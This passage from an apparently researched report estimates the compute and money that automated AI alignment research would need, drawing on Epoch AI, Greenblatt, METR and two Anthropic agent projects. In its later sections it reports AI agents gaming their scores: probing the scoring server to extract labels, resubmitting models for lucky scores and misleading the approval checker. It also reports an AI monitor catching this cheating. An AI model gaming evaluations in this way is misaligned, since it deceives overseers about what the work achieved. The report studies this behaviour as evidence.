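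With the first method, OpenAI could run 80 million "digital workers", and with the second, between 2.4 million and 24 million. These figures account for humans working eight hours a day. Epoch AI's median estimate is 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI also mentions an older method, which divides a company's computing power by a guess at the computing power of the human brain and gives only about 100,000 workers.

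The METR comparison is the best of these because it is based on work that an AI system did. But it covers only software tasks with clear instructions, and it doesn't account for work that GPT-5 can't do however many tokens it uses. No value of *k* properly describes an AI system that can do nine tenths of a researcher's job but fails at the rest. The system would produce an enormous amount of the work it can do and still need people for the remainder.

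The same problem arises outside alignment. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* estimates how much electricity AI labour would use, and it describes the number of tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured.

For alignment research, *k* probably also varies a lot between kinds of project. Ord notes that extra inference helps most when someone can check the answer objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming. Training a model to detect deliberate faults in another model comes close to meeting this condition, since the researcher knows where the faults are. An argument about whether a training method will still work on systems smarter than people is much harder to check, and even a thousand attempts at one are of little use if nobody can tell which is right.

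### Longer reasoning, fewer researchers

Under Finnveden's square-root rule, making a model more capable through a larger training run increases the number of copies that can be run, because the larger run comes with more chips and only moderately raises the compute needed to run each copy. Making a model more capable through longer reasoning, the subject of Ord's warning about inference, reduces the number of copies because it raises *k* without adding chips. If an AI system needs 10,000 tokens to match a second of research, rather than the 100 Finnveden assumed, his 200,000 researchers become 2,000, and a fifth of the chips supports 400.

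Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can improve results as much as using three to ten times as much training compute. At the top of that range, a laboratory with ten times Finnveden's chips could get equally good researchers in two ways. It could train a model with ten times the compute and run about 630,000 researcher-equivalents, or let the original model think ten times as long and run 200,000. The second option gives less than a third as many researchers, but the laboratory could start at once instead of waiting for a training run to finish.

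Extra reasoning can also be a very inefficient way to improve results. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 model on a set of visual puzzles in late 2024, o3 scored 75.7% at its lower compute setting and 87.5% with about 170 times as many tokens. The same compute could therefore run only about 1/170 as many copies at the higher setting. Developers have since reached such scores with much less compute, so this result is better evidence about a model at the limit of its abilities than about how much compute the same ability will need a year later.

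An estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, depends on that distinction. Earlier calculations had suggested that when AI systems first outperformed top human experts, there would be enough compute to run tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents. Greenblatt argued that the number might at first be far smaller if the systems relied on long reasoning to reach that level.

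Greenblatt started from the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, about $570,000 an hour, and assumed that spending would triple every year. After three years it would be $15 million an hour. He supposed that a top human expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI system of equal ability costs ten times as much. The budget would then pay for 5,000 AI systems at a time. He multiplied this by four because AI systems work about four hours for each hour that a person works, and got 20,000 human-equivalents.

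The spending assumption has held up so far, since OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. The assumption that AI costs ten times as much as people was only an illustration, but it shows how high *k* could go. At $20 per million tokens, $3,000 an hour buys about 42,000 tokens a second.

Greenblatt expected the shortage to be brief. He wrote that OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini about a year and a half after GPT-4, and that the newer model cost about a hundredth as much to use. He considered the two roughly equal in overall capability, which implies a twentyfold improvement in efficiency per year. He acknowledged that he had chosen a striking example, but he expected AI systems to speed up the research that produces such gains. Fiftyfold growth in a year would turn 20,000 human-equivalents into a million.

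Most of that growth would have to come from better software. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce with a fixed model is growing 3.4 times a year. For fiftyfold growth in a year, the compute needed to run each human-equivalent would also have to fall about fifteenfold. Greenblatt later commented that the period when expert-level AI costs more than a person might last three months or less. At a fifteenfold annual improvement, an AI system would take ten months to go from ten times the cost of a person to the same cost, so his comment implies much faster progress than his main example.

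The number of automated alignment researchers a laboratory could run would therefore depend heavily on timing. At the start of this period, when expert-level systems are scarce, the field might have 1,000 or 4,000 of them, depending on the share of compute given to alignment. A year later the same share could support 200,000. But Greenblatt points out that by the time expert-level systems take little compute to run, the laboratory may also be able to run a small number of systems well beyond human ability, which are the ones the alignment research was supposed to make safe.

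Ord sees a possible benefit in the early shortage. If the first human-level systems cost more than people, they can't take over much of the economy immediately. Safety researchers could study and use them in the meantime, if someone pays for it.

### The fleets in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many AI researchers OpenBrain could run. He assumed it would use 6% of its compute to run them throughout 2027, on specialised chips it had designed itself.

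The first four columns below are Dean's figures, and the other two are calculated from them. Dean assigns 3% of the company's internal compute to alignment. The last column assumes that alignment also gets 3% of the AI researchers and that *k* is 100.

| Quarter of 2027 | H100-equivalents running AI researchers | Copies | Tokens per second, per copy | Total tokens per second | Researcher-equivalents for alignment |
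|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million | 21,000 |
| Second | 600,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million | 35,000 |
| Third | 800,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million | 54,000 |
| Fourth | 1 million | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million | 77,000 |

With a 20% share, the last column would range from 138,000 to 516,000. Even with a 3% share, alignment research would have far more workers than it has ever had, if *k* is near 100. If *k* is instead 42,000 tokens, as Greenblatt's example implies, the 21,000 researchers in the first quarter would drop to about 50.

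The fleet grows because the company gets more chips and because the average model it runs shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion as its software improves. Dean's summary gives a figure of a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of the year, which is higher than the figure in his table. The table's 430 tokens a second is about 32 times human speed, based on Dean's assumption that people think at ten words a second.

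A fixed set of chips can run many slow copies of an AI researcher or a few fast ones. Dean calculated that chips with the computing power of 100,000 H100s could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or about 20 million tokens a second in total. They could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, but the total would fall to 1.35 million tokens a second, because chips that serve only a few requests at a time spend most of their time fetching the same parameters. Making each copy 30 times faster would therefore reduce total output by more than nine tenths. This might still be worthwhile for a project with a three-month lead, if the research has to happen in sequence.

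Dean's hardware forecast has held up so far. He expected the leading company to have about 7 million H100-equivalents in early 2027. OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which would grow to 6.8 million a year later if it quadruples in 2026, as forecast. But Dean called his estimates of how the company would divide its compute, including the 6% and the 3%, "a best guess not an informed forecast". He kept the 6% low because running more AI researchers would leave too little compute for their experiments.

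### What does a researcher's thinking cost?

By the same conversion, a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year at 100 tokens a second uses 720 million tokens, which cost $14,400 at $20 per million. The $20 is a round figure for this example. In May 2026, the list price per million output tokens was $4 for Kimi K2.6 and about $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

This leaves out the text that the model reads, which developers charge for separately. Input tokens are cheaper than output tokens, especially when the developer can reuse stored results from processing the same text earlier, but an agent reads far more than it writes. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for each output token, with 80% of the input tokens charged at the reduced price for reused text. On those assumptions, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ($60 per million) or 25 million from Kimi K2.6 ($12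 per million), including the necessary input.

The table applies these prices to a year of 2,000 working hours, with *k* ten times lower and ten times higher than Finnveden's guess.

| Tokens per researcher-second | Output tokens per year | Output only, at $20 per million | With input, Kimi K2.6 | With input, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 million | $1,440 | $864 | $4,320 |
| 100 | 720 million | $14,400 | $8,640 | $43,200 |
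| 1,000 | 7.2 billion | $144,000 | $86,400 | $432,000 |

Greenblatt's figure of $300 an hour for a top expert comes to $600,000 over the same 2,000 hours. At the Opus 4.7 price, an AI researcher's thinking would cost that much at a *k* of about 1,400. At a lower *k* the AI system would be cheaper, and at 100 tokens a second it would cost about 7% as much as the expert. This comparison assumes that the system can do the expert's job.

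Two real-world figures suggest that 100 may be too low. The nine agents in Anthropic's April 2026 demonstration used $22.50 of compute per agent-hour, as reported by The Next Web, which would be $45,000 over 2,000 hours. This is close to the middle row for Opus 4.7, but an agent-hour isn't equivalent to a researcher-hour, and the figure may include experiments as well as inference. The median member of OpenAI's research organisation was recently using $2,400 of inference a day at list prices, or $14,400 in six days. These people were still doing much of the work themselves, with AI systems as assistants, so an AI system that completely replaced one of them might well use more.

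List prices are also an uncertain guide to what the thinking would cost a laboratory. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI charges about twice what it costs to serve its models, so internal use would cost about half the list price, but only if the chips would otherwise stand idle. If a laboratory could sell every token it produces, it loses the full price of each token it uses for alignment research.

Such shortages may become more common. By Epoch AI's rough indicators, demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips can produce with a given model is growing 3.4-fold. If they do, prices for the best models would rise, and the increase could be large once those models can do the work of people who cost $300 an hour. A laboratory that planned to pay $43,200 a year for each automated researcher would have to bid against every other employer who wanted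 one.

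## How much compute do the experiments need on top of the thinking?

20,000 chips running the thinking of 90,000 researchers would have no capacity left for experiments. The researchers could read, argue and write code, but they couldn't train or probe a model to test an idea. The formula for total compute has a separate term, *e*, for the experiment compute each researcher uses.

One estimate of the compute needed for experiments comes from a comment in an online forum discussion about speeding up AI research. The commenter thought that a company with capable AI researchers would probably spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference, and perhaps far more if the systems didn't have to reason at great length. The commenter then assumed that each researcher gets "2k gpu hours" and multiplied $2 per GPU-hour by 2,000, by 24 and by 365 to get $35,040,000 a year. That is the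 cost of running 2,000 GPUs continuously for a year, or 17.5 million GPU-hours. The quoted wording is a slip, since 2,000 GPU-hours would cost only $4,000.

This was a quick guess about capabilities research, and the 2,000 GPUs were only an assumption. That is also a lot for one researcher. Even if OpenAI's Superalignment team had received its full 20% of OpenAI's compute from the start, it would have had about 800 chips per person.

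The fivefold ratio and the $35 million are also consistent only if a researcher's thinking costs about $7 million a year. The table below gives the ratio for other thinking costs. It assumes that an AI researcher works all 8,760 hours of the year and that output tokens cost $60 per million (input included), the price used earlier for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Tokens per researcher-second | Thinking, per year | $35 million of experiments, as a multiple of thinking |
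|---|---|---|
| 100 | $190,000 | 185 |
| 1,000 | $1.9 million | 19 |
| 3,700 | $7 million | 5 |
| 14,000 | $26 million | 1.3 |

The last row is close to Greenblatt's example of an AI expert that costs $3,000 an hour. Some people already spend in this range on inference. At list prices, the researcher at the 90th percentile of use at OpenAI used $23,000 of inference a day in October 2026, which would be $8.4 million over a full year. The median researcher used $2,400 a day, which would be $876,000 a year. So a ratio of five is plausible for a heavy user with 2,000 GPUs, but a planner can't assume it holds for every inference estimate.

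### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each person at their company. Each copy had that person's skills and thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much cognitive labour. The compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and running the copies used none of it.

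The scenario therefore isolates the question of experiments. Most of the five thought the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on progress. One said this was already true, because their company had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

The interviewees estimated how much faster a past project would have gone and how long several years of ordinary progress would take. The last column below shows the speed-ups calculated from their answers.

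| Researcher | One past project | Overall progress | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 3 years in 2; 30 years in 10 | 1.5x to 3x |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3x |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, perhaps much more | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 10x | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5x to 10x |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3x to 10x |

Forethought summarises the range of answers as 2 to 20 times faster progress. Even at the top of that range, 900 times as much labour produces only 20 times as much progress.

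The researchers disagreed about how much AIs could make up for scarce chips by thinking better. The AIs might avoid bugs, stop hopeless runs early and choose experiments that reveal more. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible would speed them up by 5%, while Researcher 3 thought it would make them ten times faster. Estimates of the speedup from better allocation of staff and chips ranged from 5% to a hundredfold.

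They agreed somewhat more about small experiments. A small experiment runs quickly, so most of the time goes into writing the code, and abundant AI labour would save much of that time. But the results are only useful if they hold for larger models. Epoch AI notes that a few "scale-dependent" changes, which help more as training compute grows, may account for much of the measured improvement in training efficiency. A laboratory that ran only small experiments could underrate those changes.

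The interviews are a weak basis for a forecast because they covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own professional networks. Forethought says these people probably represent researchers who expect fast progress. They also answered before AI agents did much research. Their answers are most useful as a check on formulas that appear more precise.

### A formula for labour and compute

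In the 2026 debate over how much AI speeds up AI research, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula that he credits to Greenblatt:

*rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45*

This model uses a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which progress in the software for building AI depends on labour, both human and AI, and on R&D compute. A 1% increase in labour raises progress by about 0.55%, and a 1% increase in compute raises it by about 0.45%. The exponents, 0.55 and 0.45, add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles progress.

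| Labour | R&D compute | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100x | Unchanged | 12.6x |
| 100x | 10x | 35x |
| 100x | 100x | 100x |
| Unchanged | 100x | 7.9x |

A hundredfold increase in labour alone therefore yields about an eighth of what it yields with a matching increase in compute.

For the 900-fold increase in the Forethought scenario, the formula gives a speed-up of 42 times, about twice the highest answer from the interviews. To match the interview range of 2 to 20, the exponent on labour would have to be between 0.10 and 0.44. The comparison is rough, because the interviewees were thinking about years of progress, over which the easy improvements would run out. Still, it suggests that 0.55 may be too high when labour grows enormously and compute doesn't.

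A simpler calculation from the forum discussion gives an even smaller speedup. Suppose employees spend half their time writing code and half waiting for training runs. If they write code ten times as fast, a project takes 55% of its former time, so output rises by about 80%. Even instant coding would only double output. Greenblatt's formula gives 3.5 times as much progress for ten times as much labour, because it assumes that people can always find a use for extra labour without extra chips. The reply in the discussion was that a company would reorganise its work to spend less time waiting. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how far a company could do this.

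For smaller changes, the formula agrees better with other judgements. METR (2026) published a guess in July that Anthropic's overall R&D would go twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. The formula gives a speedup of 1.99 for the same productivity gain. But both figures are informed guesses, and neither comes from an experiment in which a laboratory varied labour and compute separately.

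Researchers in OpenAI's survey would trade 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents. When asked separately how much of the team's headcount they would trade, their median answer was 40%. If each sacrifice just offsets the value of the agents, losing 30% of compute must reduce the team's output as much as losing 40% of its people. With exponents that add up to 1, this implies about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute. The result is only suggestive, but it again gives compute more weight than Greenblatt's formula does.

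### Dividing a fixed number of chips

Once AI systems do all the research, labour also runs on chips. If labour is proportional to inference compute, then under Greenblatt's formula a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips makes the most progress by dividing them in proportion to the exponents, with 55% for thinking and 45% for experiments. Experiments would then use about 0.8 times as much compute as inference. The forum commenter's five-to-one ratio would be the best choice only if the exponents were about 0.17 for labour and 0.83 for compute.

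Part of the gap may come from what counts as labour. Greenblatt's Redwood Research post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, measures AI assistance by how much faster employees would have to do all their work to be equally useful without it. A researcher who works four times as fast can build each step on the last, whereas four copies working in parallel may have the same ideas and run the same tests. If extra copies add less and less useful labour, the laboratory should run fewer of them and give each one more chips.

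The table below divides the 20,000 chips from the 2023 pledge in several ways. It uses the earlier estimate of 460 tokens a second per chip for GPT-5 and 100 tokens per researcher-second, and it leaves out monitoring.

| Division | Chips for thinking | Chips for experiments | Researcher-equivalents | Experiment chips each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | 20,000 | 0 | 90,000 | 0 |
| 55 to 45 | 11,000 | 9,000 | 50,000 | 0.2 |
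| 1 to 5 | 3,300 | 16,700 | 15,000 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 GPUs per researcher | 2 | 19,998 | 10 | 2,000 |

The same chips could support 50,000 researchers, with five or six sharing each experiment chip, or ten researchers with a small cluster each. An estimate that gives only the number of researchers leaves out the most important choice here, which is how many experiment chips each researcher gets.

### How much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI?

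Anthropic provides the nearest thing to a real-world test, because its researchers have gained a lot of AI labour in a short time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, whose median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Under the formula, four times as much labour with the same compute produces 2.1 times as much progress.

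METR then examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the result quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

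METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but called that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. If labour really had risen twelvefold, the formula would give a 3.9-fold acceleration even without more compute, well above what METR measured. Labour would need to be 3.2 times its previous trend to explain a 1.9-fold acceleration on its own.

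Karthik Tadepalli objects to the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more R&D compute. In the formula, the extra progress from one more chip depends on how much labour there is per chip. If labour triples, an extra chip is more valuable than before until the number of chips has tripled too. A company that can buy chips at a constant price, and values each unit of progress as it did before, should therefore increase R&D compute by the same factor as labour.

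When labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and compute for 45%, measured in logarithms so that successive multiplications add up. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI labour and 36% for R&D compute, and the other 20% comes from causes outside the calculation. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share below half. He adds that the main result doesn't depend on this exact formula.

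METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This doesn't rule out growth in experiment compute as a cause, because a laboratory can keep its main training runs on trend while giving researchers many more chips for experiments. METR saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in this. That is also compatible with Tadepalli's account, because experiments would not be a bottleneck if the company kept supplying more chips for them.

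The objection's weak point is its assumption that the price of chips stays constant. Anthropic has to buy extra chips in a tight market or take them from customers and training runs, so each further batch probably costs it more. If the cost of an extra chip doubled whenever R&D compute doubled, tripling labour would justify only about 1.5 times as much compute, and AI's share would be 62% instead of 44%. Tadepalli also argues from what Anthropic had reason to do. A record of how its R&D compute actually changed relative to the earlier trend would be much better evidence.

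METR may have seen such a record, since its access covered training compute in many areas and spending on AI agents. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

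Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the resulting progress would have required both AI and the chips. The distinction matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses a threshold in the policy when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI automating research rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

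An alignment budget has to cover both labour and chips. Suppose AI agents double the labour of every team at a laboratory, but only the capabilities teams get twice as many chips. By the formula, capabilities research goes twice as fast and alignment research 1.46 times as fast. Alignment would fall behind even with access to the same agents.

### Does alignment research need as many experiments?

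The interviews, the formula and METR's report all concern capabilities research, but alignment research has a different mix of work. Some of it is theory, which needs almost no compute beyond the thinking. Other projects involve reading transcripts of a model's behaviour, fine-tuning an existing model (training it a little further on a small set of examples), or training a new one to see whether a different method produces better behaviour.

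The table below gives rough costs for one run of each of several kinds of experiment. The sizes are invented, and the costs follow from Finnveden's assumptions that processing a token takes 4 FLOP per parameter, training on one takes 12, and a model trained from scratch uses 20 tokens per parameter. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the table assumes it costs $2 an hour.

| Task | Assumed size | GPU-hours | Cost |
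|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a small model | 10 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 3 | $7 |
| Train a very small model from scratch | 1 billion parameters | 67 | $130 |
| Fine-tune a large model | 1 trillion parameters, 100 million tokens | 330 | $670 |
| Read a million transcripts | 100 billion parameters, 10,000 tokens each | 1,100 | $2,200 |
| Reinforcement learning on a large model | 1 trillion parameters, a million attempts of 50,000 tokens | 220,000 | $440,000 |
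| Train a medium-sized model from scratch | 100 billion parameters | 670,000 | $1.3 million |
| Train a large model from scratch | 1 trillion parameters | 67 million | $130 million |

Researchers repeat runs, compare several versions and make mistakes, so real projects would cost more. But the differences between the rows are so large that this hardly affects the comparison. Fine-tuning even the large model costs less than a day of the median OpenAI researcher's inference, because somebody else has already paid to train the model. Training it from scratch costs about 200,000 times as much as fine-tuning it. The forum commenter's 2,000 GPUs could train about 26 of the medium-sized models in a year, but would need almost four years to train one large model.

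The ratio of experiments to thinking in alignment research could therefore be far below or far above five. For an AI researcher whose thinking costs $190,000 a year, fine-tuning the large model 100 times would cost $67,000, about a third as much as the thinking. Training a medium-sized model from scratch every month would cost $16 million, about 85 times as much as the thinking. Extra AI labour would be much more useful in the first case. Forethought's interviewees made a similar point about fine-tuning, which one of them described as limited more by talent than by compute.

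On this evidence, much alignment research could grow quickly without a matching increase in chips. Access to the most capable models may matter more than a large cluster, since researchers can't fine-tune a trillion-parameter model if its owner won't share it.

Alignment researchers care most about models more capable than today's, and experiments on small models may give misleading results about them. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Automated researchers who could only experiment on models that small might have rejected the method that later became standard.

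Methods that act during a model's original training take especially large amounts of compute to test. To learn whether removing certain documents from the training data makes a model safer, researchers have to train at least one model without them, and fine-tuning an existing model is a poor substitute. Researchers also have to test safeguards for a laboratory's strongest models on those models. OpenAI's safety runs in the summer of 2026 were experiments of this kind.

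A sensible programme would test ideas cheaply first and save the large runs for the most promising few. Suppose a group tests 1,000 ideas by fine-tuning the large model once for each, then tests the best ten with reinforcement learning. At the prices in the table, the 1,000 trials cost $670,000 and the ten larger runs cost $4.4 million. If testing one of those ideas then requires training a large model from scratch, that run costs about 26 times as much as all the others combined.

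## What have the first automated alignment projects cost, and what do they imply at scale?

Two Anthropic projects from 2026 show what cheap alignment experiments cost when AI agents run them. In both, the agents proposed fixes for an alignment problem, trained small models to test them, and received a score for each attempt. The researchers published a cost per agent-hour, so we can estimate the cost of a larger programme without first guessing how many tokens correspond to a second of research.

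### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The first project is the $18,000 demonstration mentioned earlier. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. Their stated aim was to turn compute into alignment progress, which was also co-author Jan Leike's aim at OpenAI.

In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels the training data and a stronger model learns from those labels, mistakes included. The weak model stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A good method gets the strong model to do better than its teacher. The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

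*PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)*

The ceiling is what the same student scores when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and gets 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

The agents' main task was to train a model to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, so a training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Each agent had its own workspace, could read the others' findings and code, and could send predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

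The $18,000 ($22.50 per agent-hour) covers model training and API calls (paid requests to a model). Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid human researchers in its second project. The agents got a much better result for about the same money, although the humans were only tuning known methods and might have gone further with more time. The $18,000 leaves out development runs, a second team of nine agents run for comparison, and the human work on the test problems.

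The second team differed only in that its agents received no starting points. Researchers had given each agent on the first team a different and deliberately vague one, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these hints, the second team's agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human baseline. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that setting research directions was the only meaningful role a human had played in the work.

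Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' results transferred unevenly. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the score improved by half a point, which is within the noise.

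Anthropic describes the method in that last trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The best method therefore seems not to have been tested at that scale. The researchers suspect that their simple way of getting judgements out of the model was to blame for the result. One trial of a lesser method is weak evidence about whether the work would transfer, but the $18,000 bought no demonstrated improvement to a model that anyone uses.

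The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the PGR went up. The researchers predicted none of this. They disqualified the entries they caught, but limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was as tight as about ten in hundreds of hours.

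### Ten known alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved from one problem to ten in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose well-known faults with public benchmarks, and for each fault they picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method, and submitted its code to another AI system, which checked it against the rules. The agents couldn't use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Each approved method then got about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100.

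Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They averaged this share over three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if any benchmark showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The results below are from the first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

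| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Methods tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | 44 |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 163 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% | 151 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 152 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes | 60% | 170 |
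| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | 209 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% | 162 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 200 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 188 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% | 221 |

The best methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

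The agents cost about $4 an hour in inference. This excludes the training chips, whose cost can be estimated from details in the paper. Five agents working for 48 hours would use about $960 of inference. Each team tried 166 methods on average, which would take 83 GPU-hours at half an hour each. If an H200 costs $3 an hour, training adds about $250, for a total of around $1,200 per failure before the cost of scoring the models and checking the code. Experiments therefore cost about a quarter as much as inference, whereas the forum commenter quoted earlier expected them to cost at least five times as much.

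#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours per idea. They submitted 30 ideas, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored the same way as the agents' methods.

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. If that figure is elapsed time for a team of five agents, each failure took an average of 32 agent-hours and $128 of inference. The humans spent at most 34 hours per failure on average, which would cost about $5,100 at $150 an hour. On these figures, an agent did roughly as much work per hour as a human, at less than a thirtieth of the price.

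That rate can't be used as a general conversion to researcher-equivalents, because the humans had no chance to run experiments. At the average pace, a team of agents had tried about 22 methods and seen the score of each after 6.4 hours, while the humans' work ended with a written proposal. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. A researcher who saw a zero would normally fix the method and try again.

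Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison. They add that the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards, and that researchers at leading laboratories might have proposed stronger ideas. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method from each of several runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while the average across all ideas from six human researchers was 20%. These averages are not directly comparable either, and the agents' best method beat the best human one by only 20%.

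The check on general abilities was also loose. It would reliably catch only a fall of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. In the first version of the paper, the authors wrote that the methods preserved general capability, but they later changed this to "largely preserving" and removed "reliably" from the title.

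In 30 runs the agents started from a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which bears on Clark's remark about who sets the direction. For faults like these, human advice on methods may no longer be worth paying for. People still chose the faults, built and checked the benchmarks, and wrote the rules.

#### Cheating, and a larger model

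An AI monitor examined the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it used training data made to resemble a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the system that approved methods (some cases fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. The agents often described what they were doing in their reasoning, which made them easier to catch. Chen and colleagues warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the evaluations.

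They also reversed the usual arrangement and had Claude Sonnet 5 improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent was optimizing for that particular audit, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's full procedure. It does suggest that agents can do useful work on a large model with few experiments. The authors don't give the trial's cost, which would be the most useful number for planning.

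### From one agent to 10,000

The table below shows the cost of running agents all year, or 8,760 hours each, at the two reported rates. The last column compares the total with the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025.

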